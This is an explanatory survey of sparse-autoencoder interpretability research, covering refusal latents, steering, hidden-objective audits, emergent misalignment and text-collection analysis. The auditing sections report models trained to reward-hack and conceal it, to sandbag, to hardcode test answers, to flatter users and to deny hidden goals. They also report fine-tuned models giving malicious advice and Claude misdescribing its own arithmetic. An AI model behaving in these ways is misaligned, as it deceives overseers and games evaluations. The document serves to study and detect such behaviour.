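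The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it apologised and said it could find no record of him. They traced the start of the apology to a group of "can't answer" latents. Latents that are active on nearly any user message strengthened this group, which suggests that the model declines by default. Latents for unfamiliar names strengthened it further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, latents for known entities and known answers suppressed the group, and the model answered "Basketball".

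To test this account, the researchers strengthened the known-answer latents in the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same latents in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes answered with words like "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

In this account, a hallucination can arise when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer latents were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and held back the "can't answer" latents. When the researchers substantially weakened the active known-entity and known-answer latents, the model eventually declined to answer. For a less well-known author,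 those latents were inactive and the model declined without intervention.

Both studies link recognition to refusal, but their results differ on whether the latents for unfamiliar names can cause refusal on their own. Strengthening the unknown-entity latent was enough to make Gemma refuse, but strengthening the latents for unfamiliar names did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan. Models may also differ in whether they refuse or answer by default. Kazei found no concentrated latent for made-up answers in Qwen3-1.7B and interprets such answers as the model's ordinary attempt to answer with the fact missing, so this model appears to answer by default.

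### Steering within the natural range

Anthropic's researchers had to steer at strengths well above the latents' normal activity to get interesting effects, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Che and Li tested the same concern on the two Gemma latents. They first repeated the published steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, at strength 400. The share of replies that gave no answer rose from 33% to 79%. The original study's scoring method, which counted stock phrases, would have put the second figure at 92%, so part of the reported effect came from the scoring.

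They then set the unknown-entity latent to chosen values at only the last token of the name. Its unaltered score on these questions reached at most 31.7, while the published steering pushes it to about 118. Setting it to 15.5, a high but natural value, changed the share of non-answers by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to 118 raised the share by 12 points.

The known-entity latent did no better in a test that used two names for the same thing, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its rarer name, BFP4F. Across 500 pairs of names, the model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used the common name. Copying the whole residual stream vector from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 points, while copying only the latent's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Most of what the model gains from recognising the common name is therefore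 in the residual stream vector at that token, but this latent carries hardly any of it.

Kazei tested three directions in Qwen3-1.7B, taken from an SAE latent, a probe and direct optimisation. They were 50 to 81 degrees apart, but pushing along any of them turned most made-up answers into the opening words of a refusal. Only about a third of those openings became real refusals, and in the rest the model went back to giving an answer. Writing the opening words into the reply, without changing the activations, produced real refusals at the same rate. Pushing the other way turned refusals mostly into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that these directions control how the reply opens and have little to do with what the model knows. If Gemma behaves similarly, a very strong push may mainly change how its replies open, and counting refusal phrases overstates how much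 steering changes the way the model uses its knowledge.

Other later results are also mixed. Che and Li cite a 2026 replication by Vicentino on a Qwen model. In that replication, steering a single latent did not improve how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, and removing several latents at once increased hallucination.

### The same split without an SAE

Anyone with a list of known and unknown entities can skip the SAE, average the activations over each group and subtract one average from the other. This mean-difference direction can be used for both detection and steering. Ferrando and colleagues compared their latents with random ones, so their experiments don't show whether this simpler method would have worked as well. Several studies from 2026 are relevant to this question.

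Simple methods detect unknown entities better than an SAE latent does. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about 50 invented entities and 50 real ones. A linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.0 from layer 5 onwards, and a mean-difference direction also reached 1.0. An SAE latent was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones. Names like "Norlandia" are easy to recognise as invented, so the perfect scores are weak evidence about obscure real entities, but the SAE latent was tested on the same easy names.

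Steering results vary with the model and the data. In Galeone and colleagues' experiment, adding the mean-difference direction made refusals rarer, the opposite of what they wanted, and they suspect that it had picked up differences in how the prompts were built. Strengthening the SAE latent up to 50 times left refusals unchanged. (It was a different latent from the one Ferrando and colleagues used.)

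*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found that a plain mean difference was enough to control refusals. The direction was the average activation for known entities minus the average for unknown and invented ones. Steering against it raised refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and steering along it reduced refusals about unknown and invented entities to zero. Random directions of the same length made the output incoherent and produced no refusals in Polish, the language of the test. In at least one model, therefore, the effect that made the SAE latents notable can be produced in both directions without an SAE.

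Che and Li made the most direct comparison, testing latents and directions on the same 148 pairs of questions in Gemma. Each pair matches a question about a known entity with one about an unknown entity. Non-answers were 27.7 points more common for the unknown entities. In a test they call installation, Che and Li copied the value of a latent or direction from the unknown question into the known one and measured how much of this difference it produced. In removal, they copied the value from the known question into the unknown one and measured how much of the difference disappeared. They ran the same tests on a mean-difference direction in Llama 3.1 8B, using 400 pairs with a difference of 44.8 points.

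| What Che and Li changed | Share of the difference installed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-entity latent | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gemma, known-entity latent | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, mean-difference direction | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Llama, mean-difference direction | 0.89 | 0.07 |

In Gemma, the mean-difference direction did better than either latent in both tests, and the latents' effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The concept seems to affect the model's behaviour more than these particular latents do. But the mean difference is not the whole mechanism. In Llama, this direction could almost reproduce the behaviour, but removing it changed little, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information.

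A single latent may also be too small a unit to judge SAEs by. To check their method, Che and Li applied it to 147 latents in the small model Pythia-70M that together track whether a subject is singular or plural. Installation and removal each accounted for about 95% of the difference in the model's choice of verb. Nobody has reported the same test on a larger set of entity latents.

*MoRFI* (2026) extended this work by looking for latents whose activity shifted steadily as fine-tuning data contained more facts that the model did not know. Such fine-tuning can suppress knowledge the model already has. Steering with the best single latents recovered many suppressed facts and improved answers substantially more than steering with one composite direction for the whole shift. But the composite was itself built from SAE latents, so the result does not show that single latents work better than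 a mean difference taken directly from the activations.

The SAE was not necessary for detection once someone had thought of dividing entities into known and unknown, and it has shown no clear advantage in steering. Its latents do come with texts that a person can read, and Ferrando and colleagues used these to learn that their error latent responds to undisclosed information. A mean-difference direction comes with no such texts, but researchers could interpret it by reading the passages that score highest on it, as they can with a probe.

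## Finding a hidden goal or the cause of unexpected behaviour

A person auditing a model for unwanted goals usually doesn't know in advance what to look for, whereas Ferrando and colleagues already knew which distinction they wanted to find when they searched for entity latents. Training may have given the model a goal its developers never intended, and questioning the model may produce a denial. To find out which tools help, researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model and test whether an auditor who knows nothing about the flaw can identify it. In other studies, researchers start from a strange behaviour that people have already noticed and look for its cause.

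### A hidden goal and a search of the training data

In March 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues published an early test of such an audit, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model a reward-hacking objective and trained it to conceal that objective. Reward hacking means earning high training scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing what the scores were meant to encourage. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had trained into it. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

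An SAE-based method at first seemed best for this task, but semantic search turned out to be a good alternative, as Marks acknowledged in an online discussion. Semantic search finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording. It turns the query and every passage into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. It can search a model's training data without using the model's activations.

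Marks drew two lessons from comparisons like this one, where a simple method also works. The SAE was less necessary than it seemed, so its success is weaker evidence for SAEs in particular. The task was also easier than it seemed, so there may be fewer problems than he had thought where looking inside a model beats other methods. How much each lesson applies depends on the simple method. When linear probes matched SAEs at finding spurious correlations, Marks mostly drew the first lesson, because probes also examine activations. In the audit, the alternative did not examine the model's internals, so he took the result almost entirely as a sign that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised.

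One reply to Marks largely agreed. It argued that many questions about why today's models do something can be answered without looking inside them, but that this may not be true of later models.

Semantic search also has requirements. The auditor needs the training data, but Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) note in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* that external auditors can generally only send inputs to an unreleased model and read its outputs. The auditor also has to think of a query, which is harder without a suspicion to start from. Finally, the training data has to contain text that reveals the goal, and it doesn't always.

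### A persona behind emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The cause is hard to see in the training data, because the examples contain only requests for Python code and flawed programs in reply.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI set out to explain this effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that it was not specific to code by fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. All of these datasets caused broad misalignment. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

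They measured the effect with 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The misalignment score was the percentage of answers that a second language model classified as showing malicious intent to harm or control people, or as promoting illegal or unethical acts.

They then compared GPT-4o's latents before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing. They had trained the SAE on the middle layer of the base model with about 136 billion tokens of text. It had 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active on each token. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 questions and calculated how much each latent's average activity had risen. They numbered the latents by the size of this rise, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest.

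A latent can become more active without causing misalignment, so the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents. They adjusted the steering strength for the most promising ones so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent, and kept the ten latents that had the strongest effect on misalignment. Adding the direction of one of these latents to the original model's activations made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed their misalignment.

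Latent #10, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" latent, had the strongest effect. It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, and in chat data it is active on requests that the model play an unscrupulous character. Several of the other nine latents are related to sarcasm, including one that is active on long passages of satirical bad advice.

These texts suggested that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training data, some of them malicious. On this explanation, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because that makes the training answers more likely. Those characters also do other harmful things, so the misbehaviour spreads to unrelated questions. As further support, a reasoning model also became broadly misaligned when the researchers used reinforcement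 learning to reward wrong answers, without showing it examples of them. Because a reward carries very little information, this result suggests that the model already had some representation of the behaviour.

No single latent explains everything the misaligned models did. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm latents did produce errors. No fine-tuned model's mix of bad behaviours matched the effect of any one latent.

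### How much the SAE contributed

The researchers in this study knew the behaviour from the start and used it to choose the latents, but they did not know what concept explained it. Nobody had told them to look for a type of character, and they had no obvious reason to build a dataset of villains' speech to study insecure code. In this respect the result fits Peng and colleagues' definition of discovery.

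The SAE would have helped somewhat even without the 44 questions. When Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only the models' activity on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. A person reading the 100 descriptions might have noticed them, but would not have known which latents mattered, since the steering test requires some way to recognise the bad behaviour.

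Some of the reasoning models also wrote about taking on a "bad boy" persona before they answered. A researcher could have read this and arrived at the persona explanation without an SAE, at least for models that write out their reasoning. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with the SAE than with simpler ways of studying activations. Their account is useful because they tried both, but it is not a measured comparison.

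Fine-tuning repaired the models without an SAE. Training a misaligned model on correct code for 35 steps reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%, even though the misalignment came from training on code.

The latent may be more useful as a warning. Its rise in activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, though this is less impressive because the researchers had picked the latent for rising in many of those same models. A test on mixed data is more convincing. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the latent's activity rose substantially while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when bad examples made up about 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero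 on the 44 questions but had become more deceptive in other tests.

Wang and colleagues regard their audit as fairly easy. The misbehaviour was obvious and easy to reproduce, and a set of questions that brought it out already existed. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so the change they were looking for was likely one of the largest inside the model. Ordinary training before release changes many things at once, and a ranking by increased activity would contain all of them.

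Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) have since found similar latents in four openly available models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, they compared latents before and after harmful fine-tuning. Latents for sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, while those related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant became less active. Steering with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones back almost to normal. The researchers also searched for the origin of these latents in a million web documents from a public training corpus, and found many stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This supports the idea that the personas come from ordinary human writing and that fine-tuning only strengthens them.

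The original study ranked latents by how much their activity rose, so those that fell most were at the bottom of the list. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the latent that fell most is associated with explanatory writing. Restoring it realigned the misaligned models more strongly than any other latent did, with a misalignment score below 1%.

### Ranking latents by their effect on an answer

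Ranking latents by how much their activity changes can miss those that matter, because a large change in activity does not necessarily have a large effect on behaviour. This ranking also requires two closely related models, one with the fault and one without. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, propose a ranking that needs only the faulty model and examples of its good and bad answers to the same prompts.

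Their method estimates how much less likely an answer would become if a latent's direction were set to its usual level. Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, and d the latent's direction. The loss L is low when the model finds the given answer likely, and g is the gradient of L, which describes how L responds to small changes in a. The attribution of the latent at that token is:

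δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

The first bracket is the effect of moving a little along the direction. The second is how far the activation lies from its average along that direction. Suppose g·d is −0.2, so each unit along d lowers the loss by 0.2, and the activation is 4 units above its average. Then δ is 0.8, so returning to the average would raise the loss by about 0.8. If the activation were at its average, δ would be zero however steep the gradient was. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant over those 4 units, which isn't always true.

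The researchers average δ over the prompt's tokens for a bad answer, do the same for a good answer to the same prompt, and subtract. A latent that affects the likelihood of both answers equally cancels out. Doing this with activations instead of δ would give zero, because the prompt is identical in both cases. An ordinary mean-difference direction would therefore have to be computed from activations on the answers themselves or on different prompts.

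Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of answers to test the method on a model that had become misaligned after training on wrong health advice. They took the top 100 latents by attribution and the top 100 by change in activity, and steered with each. More of the latents chosen by attribution could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a test with 148 pairs on a second model, which sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

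The same latent ranked first by attribution in both models. It is most active on long, emotionally charged political arguments, and steering with it makes answers provocative and aggressive. It also produced each fault more strongly than any other latent, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. Few people would have guessed that flattering a user's beliefs and giving malicious answers involved the same latent. However, the experiments compare two ways of choosing latents from an SAE's dictionary, so they can't show that a dictionary from another method would have done worse.

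### Planning a rhyme

The Anthropic study that traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" latents also contains a well-known example of a mechanism the researchers did not expect. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had assumed that the model improvised, writing most of the second line before choosing a word that fitted both the rhyme and the meaning.

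The latents suggested that the model planned its rhyme in advance. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, latents for words that rhyme with "it" were active, as were latents for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents, the words leading up to the rhyme changed to suit "habit" instead. Steering changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. In 25 randomly chosen poems, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found latents for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or their tool may have missed some plans.

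Peng and colleagues use this example to explain why precise latents are valuable in discovery. If the "rabbit" latent had been active for every animal, it would have been hard to tell whether the model was representing a particular rhyme.

Once researchers knew that models might plan, they could test for it without an SAE. *What's the plan?* (2026) used mean-difference steering on 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reported evidence of planning across that range. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes and activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Their probes detected the coming rhyme at the line break in all three model families they tested, more clearly in larger models. But patching showed that only the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, relied on that information to choose its rhyme.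 The two studies' results may differ because steering can make a model use a direction that it normally doesn't.

Asking the model how it works takes less effort than any of these methods, but the answer can be wrong. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths, one that estimates the sum and one that works out its last digit. When they asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

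### SAEs compared with other auditing tools

Four human teams are too few to compare many tools, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the audit. AuditBench therefore uses a language model as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests or opposing AI regulation. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents that describe it, then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

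The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always talk to the model it was investigating. In most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

The SAE tool recorded the model's activations on 50 general prompts and collected the labels of the 50 strongest latents at each token. A language model discarded the positions where the labels had no common theme, and the auditor read the remaining labels.

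With conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. All three were black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, and each used a helper model to write many varied prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques gave the auditor no advantage over conversation. The SAE tool helped little with any type of model.

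The SAE clearly helped in one case, a model that opposed AI regulation. The model had learned this position from documents and had received the weaker training against confession. Labels about AI governance and criticism of government led the auditor to ask about AI policy, which exposed the bias. Other tools still did better, including an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain words.

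| Tool, in addition to conversation | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Two of the black-box tools with a helper | 15 each |

The SAE's poor overall result was partly due to the auditor. One model wrote programs that passed tests by hardcoding the expected answers instead of solving the problem. The SAE tool returned a label about input and output formats in competitive programming, which is close to the hidden behaviour. The auditor then asked only general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for hardcoded answers. An expert might have used the label better. But Sheshadri and colleagues observed the same problem with black-box tools. A tool that only experts can use is also less valuable for audits that cover many models.

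Tools that read or alter activations also lost their advantage when the models were harder to audit. Five such tools, including the SAE, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models taught with documents and given the weaker training. On the models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Misleading output can take up auditors' time and distract them from questions that would have worked.

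### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński and colleagues set an easier task, in which the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. One model gave hints about a word but would not say it. Another followed an encoded instruction without revealing it. A third gave advice suited to a man or to a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The auditor was a small language model that read one exchange and the output of one tool, then guessed the secret.

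Thousands of latents are active on almost any text, so the researchers needed a way to decide which ones the auditor should see. They gave each latent a score:

score = average activity on the chosen tokens × log(1 / share of all tokens on which it is active)

The second factor favours rare latents. With natural logarithms, a latent that is active on half of all tokens and has an average activity of 4 scores about 2.8. One that is active on a thousandth of all tokens and has an average activity of 1 ranks higher, with a score of about 6.9.

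On ordinary questions, the auditor guessed significantly better in most settings with the SAE output than with the exchange alone. Output from the original model, which had not yet learned the secret, mostly brought no improvement, so the useful information came from the secret rather than the question. Lists of words helped more than descriptions of latents. The SAE can supply these words if we take the ones whose vectors are most similar to a latent's direction. The logit lens, a simple method that doesn't use an SAE, can also supply them by converting a middle layer's activations into the words the model would predict from them.

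With direct questions about the secret, the SAE still helped uncover the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but the best black-box methods did much better on both, with success rates above 90%. Almost nothing worked for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case its activations often contain no trace of the secret.

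An earlier draft of the study reported much better results on the secret word for methods that read activations. For that draft, the researchers had trained two of the models only on examples related to the secret, which biased the models' activations towards it even when it was irrelevant. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations, and the advantage disappeared. Other tests on narrowly trained models may have the same flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that develop gradually in ordinary training.

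Black-box auditing has also found behaviours that nobody planted. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel. The agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, as well as behaviours that Anthropic describes in the system card published with Claude 4. An SAE has to improve on this kind of search to be worth using in an audit.

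At least one type of flaw may not be detectable just by talking to a model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game in which some models deliberately performed below their ability. The auditors could not identify those models from inputs and outputs alone.

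## Finding patterns in text collections and faults in datasets

An auditor who has only a model's training data or its answers can still use an SAE by running those texts through a different model that has one. The auditor is then studying the texts, so it doesn't matter whether any particular model uses the concepts the SAE finds. The same approach works for texts unrelated to language models, such as headlines and political speeches.

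### From latents to hypotheses

Peng and colleagues use the question of which concepts predict clicks on a headline as an example of discovery. The example comes from a method called HypotheSAEs, which *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes as a general way to find properties of texts that predict an outcome.

Their SAE works on text embeddings instead of the residual stream. Each embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, like the ones semantic search compares. The researchers use an OpenAI model to produce embeddings of 1,536 numbers each, then train a TopK SAE on the embeddings of the collection they want to study. An SAE that only has to cover headlines, for example, needs only about a thousand latents, far fewer than an SAE for a large language model.

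The researchers then fit a regression that predicts the outcome from all the latents, with an L1 penalty on the regression weights. The penalty sets most weights to zero, and they adjust it until 20 latents remain. For each latent, they give GPT-4o ten texts on which it is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and GPT-4o proposes a concept that only the first ten contain. The weak examples are near misses, which makes the label more precise. The researchers generate three labels per latent and keep the one that best separates another 100 strong examples from 100 weak ones.

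The final test no longer uses the SAE. A cheaper language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads held-out texts and records which of the 20 concepts each one contains. A second regression then predicts the outcome from all 20 concepts together. A hypothesis counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.0025, the usual threshold of 0.05 divided by 20.

A latent may predict the outcome while its label does not, because the label describes the latent only roughly. Movva and colleagues derived a limit on how much predictive power the label can lose. Let S be the separation, the difference between the average outcome for texts with a property and for texts without it, ignoring the sign. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

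S(label) ≥ S(latent) − (1 − m)/q

Here m is the share of texts containing the concept that activate the latent, or the share of texts activating the latent that contain the concept, whichever is smaller. The number q is the share of all texts that lack the concept or the share that don't activate the latent, whichever is smaller, and it is usually close to 1. If a latent has a separation of 0.3, q is 0.95 and m is 0.9, the label's separation is at least 0.3 − 0.105, or about 0.195. If m is 0.7 instead, the subtracted term is 0.316, so the lower bound is negative and doesn't guarantee any separation.

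In the headline data, all but one of the significant hypotheses had separations between 0.09 and 0.16. With q at 0.95, a latent that separates headlines by 0.16 needs an m above roughly 0.85 before the guarantee is informative. The formula explains why accurate labels matter, but the evidence for any particular hypothesis must come from the held-back texts.

### Headlines, speeches and reviews

The headlines came from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article. Movva and colleagues paired the most and least clicked headlines from each experiment and looked for properties that predict which one got more clicks. They used 8,800 pairs for the search and 4,400 for the final test. They also searched 114,000 speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07 for properties that predict the speaker's party, and 200,000 restaurant reviews for properties that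 predict the star rating.

Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, as did headlines about embarrassing situations. Headlines with a question for the reader or a description of efforts to help a community got fewer. Each effect is small. Individually, the significant hypotheses predicted the winning headline with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58, and all 20 together reached 0.69.

The researchers compared their method with three others. BERTopic is a topic model that groups texts with similar embeddings, and a language model then labels the groups. HypoGeniC prompts a language model for hypotheses based on some texts and their outcomes, then for new ones based on the examples it gets wrong. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model label the network's units. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset.

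| Method | Significant, headlines | Significant, reviews | Significant, speeches | Total out of 60 | Cost and time for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29, 18 minutes |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92, 15 hours |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19, 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02, 10 hours |

The cost differences come from how often each method calls a language model. NLParam and HypoGeniC have a language model check every hypothesis against every training text, so the researchers limited them to 20,000 speeches. The SAE computes all its latents for a text at once, and a language model is needed only to label the 20 that remain after selection. BERTopic is just as cheap. Without the step that compares several labels, HypotheSAEs costs $0.15 and still does better than BERTopic.

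The total of 45 somewhat overstates the number of separate findings. Six of the 15 significant hypotheses about restaurant reviews concern bad service or badly behaved staff. The final regression penalises repetition, but with 10,000 held-out reviews, near-duplicates can each remain significant. HypoGeniC's list is also repetitive. It predicted star ratings slightly better than the SAE's list, but partly through hypotheses such as disappointment with the overall experience, which hardly explains a bad rating.

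Movva and colleagues also tested whether the methods could recover known topics. They labelled Wikipedia articles and congressional bills as positive if they belonged to certain topics, then had each method identify those topics. HypotheSAEs did best on eight of nine measures. BERTopic did better on the ninth: its hypotheses about the bills were closer in meaning to the correct topics, scoring 0.88 against 0.78. One of HypotheSAEs' hypotheses was too narrow, covering only New York State routes when the topic was roads in the north-eastern United States.

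Topic models are therefore a serious alternative to sparse autoencoders when the patterns in question are subjects. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) compares topic models with between 50 and 500 topics, and some perform badly when the number of topics is large. On an image collection, one quality score for CombinedTM fell from 79 with 100 topics to 9 with 200, while FASTopic stayed above 70 throughout. The headline task is harder for a topic model because whether a headline is surprising does not depend only on its subject. This may be why BERTopic found only one significant hypothesis there.

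### Whether the hypotheses are new, and what they mean

A statistically significant hypothesis may not be new, so Movva and colleagues compared theirs with earlier findings on the same data. Economists had listed 300 phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches. Counts of those phrases predicted party with an AUROC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from a longer run raised it to 0.74. Twenty-eight of the 33 remained significant when the regression included the phrase counts. The hypotheses are also easier to interpret than the phrases. The phrase "oil companies" suggests that the speaker is a Democrat, but only the corresponding hypothesis includes the fact that the speaker is criticising them.

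For headlines, the researchers compared their results with five hypotheses from an earlier study that used a language model. Those five reached an AUROC of 0.59, and adding the SAE's 15 significant hypotheses raised it to 0.70. All 15 remained significant in the joint regression. This comparison is better evidence of usefulness than the count of 45, because it measures what the SAE added to work by specialists. However, the method's developers produced this evidence, and two of them also led the paper that recommends SAEs for discovery.

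None of these hypotheses is a causal claim. Upworthy assigned whole headlines at random, but a writer who adds surprise to a headline usually changes other things too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of surprise. In the speeches, two of the strongest signs of a Republican speaker are the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" and talk of scheduling votes. These probably reflect the majority party's job of running the Senate more than its opinions.

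*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) proposes a way to deal with this. The step that selects latents can use any statistical model, so researchers can include other variables and keep only latents that predict the outcome after controlling for those variables. In the speeches example, they could include whether the speaker was managing Senate business, but they have to think of that variable themselves.

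*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) instead takes its hypotheses from an SAE trained on an outside collection of texts, and tests the SAE's many concepts together. The list of candidates is then fixed before anyone looks at the new data, but it may lack concepts specific to that data, which an SAE trained on the new data could pick up.

### Comparing collections without an outcome to predict

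Often a researcher has no outcome to predict, such as clicks, and wants to know how two collections of text differ or what is odd about one of them. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a toolkit for this in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. It runs each text through Llama 3.3 70B, which they call the reader model, and an existing SAE with 65,536 latents. It then records each latent's highest activation on any token. This gives every text, whether a person or a model wrote it, one long list of concept scores.

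The toolkit compares collections by calculating how often each latent is active in each one and listing the largest differences. The researchers applied it to answers from Grok-4 and nine other leading models to the same 1,000 prompts. Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in the question 20 percentage points more often than the other models and invited further conversation 46 points more often. A language model checked these differences by reading the answers.

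The alternative was to show a language model pairs of answers, ask how they differed, and then summarise or group its replies. On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences between the collections than those from the language model alone, which used two to eight times as many tokens. The saving is largest with many collections, because the SAE processes each text once and can reuse the result in every comparison. The SAE method still needs a language model to improve the labels of the top 200 latents and summarise them, so the SAE mainly reduces how much the language model has to read.

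The toolkit also looks for concepts that occur together unexpectedly. It measures this with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of texts that contain each concept and p₁₂ is the share that contains both, then

NPMI = ln(p₁₂ / (p₁p₂)) / (−ln p₁₂)

If two concepts each occur in 10% of texts and occur together in 1%, the score is 0, because chance would produce that overlap. If each occurs in 1% of texts and they always occur together, the score is 1. Many high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so the toolkit discards pairs whose labels are similar in meaning.

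Jiang and colleagues hid ten artificial texts among 990 from a public collection. Some were in Croatian and full of emojis, and others discussed the rules of baseball in slang. The SAE recovered these pairings of traits. A language model that read the whole collection found them only in some runs, depending on the order of the texts. On real data, the SAE's pairs were also more often truly correlated than those from the language model or from a topic model designed to find correlations. A person still has to read many pairs to decide which are interesting.

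In two other tasks, the researcher specifies what kind of property matters. When Jiang and colleagues grouped solutions to school maths problems, ordinary embeddings sorted them by subject, such as money or time. The SAE, restricted to latents whose labels concerned reasoning, sorted them by how the writer explained the steps. But the SAE's groups were less clear-cut. When a language model reassigned the solutions using only the group descriptions, its assignments matched the SAE's groups 55% to 75% of the time, compared with more than 90% for two of the three groups from ordinary embeddings.

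The other task was to search for texts with a given property. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned one that repeated itself. Across six collections, the SAE generally matched or beat the other search methods. Although this is a targeted task, none of the methods had labelled examples of the property, so the result doesn't show that an SAE would beat a probe trained on such examples.

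These results depend on which latents the SAE has. Search worked best on texts similar to those used to train the SAE, such as chat responses. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents had descriptions, possibly because Goodfire, the company that released the SAE, had removed many harmful ones. Someone using this SAE to look for dangerous content in a dataset could therefore miss the most relevant concepts.

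### Question marks and wrong grammar labels

People who build a detector can check their training examples the same way. They find the latents whose average activity differs most between the positive and negative examples, and ask whether those latents are related to the concept. If the latents are unrelated, the two sets may differ in some accidental way that a detector could learn.

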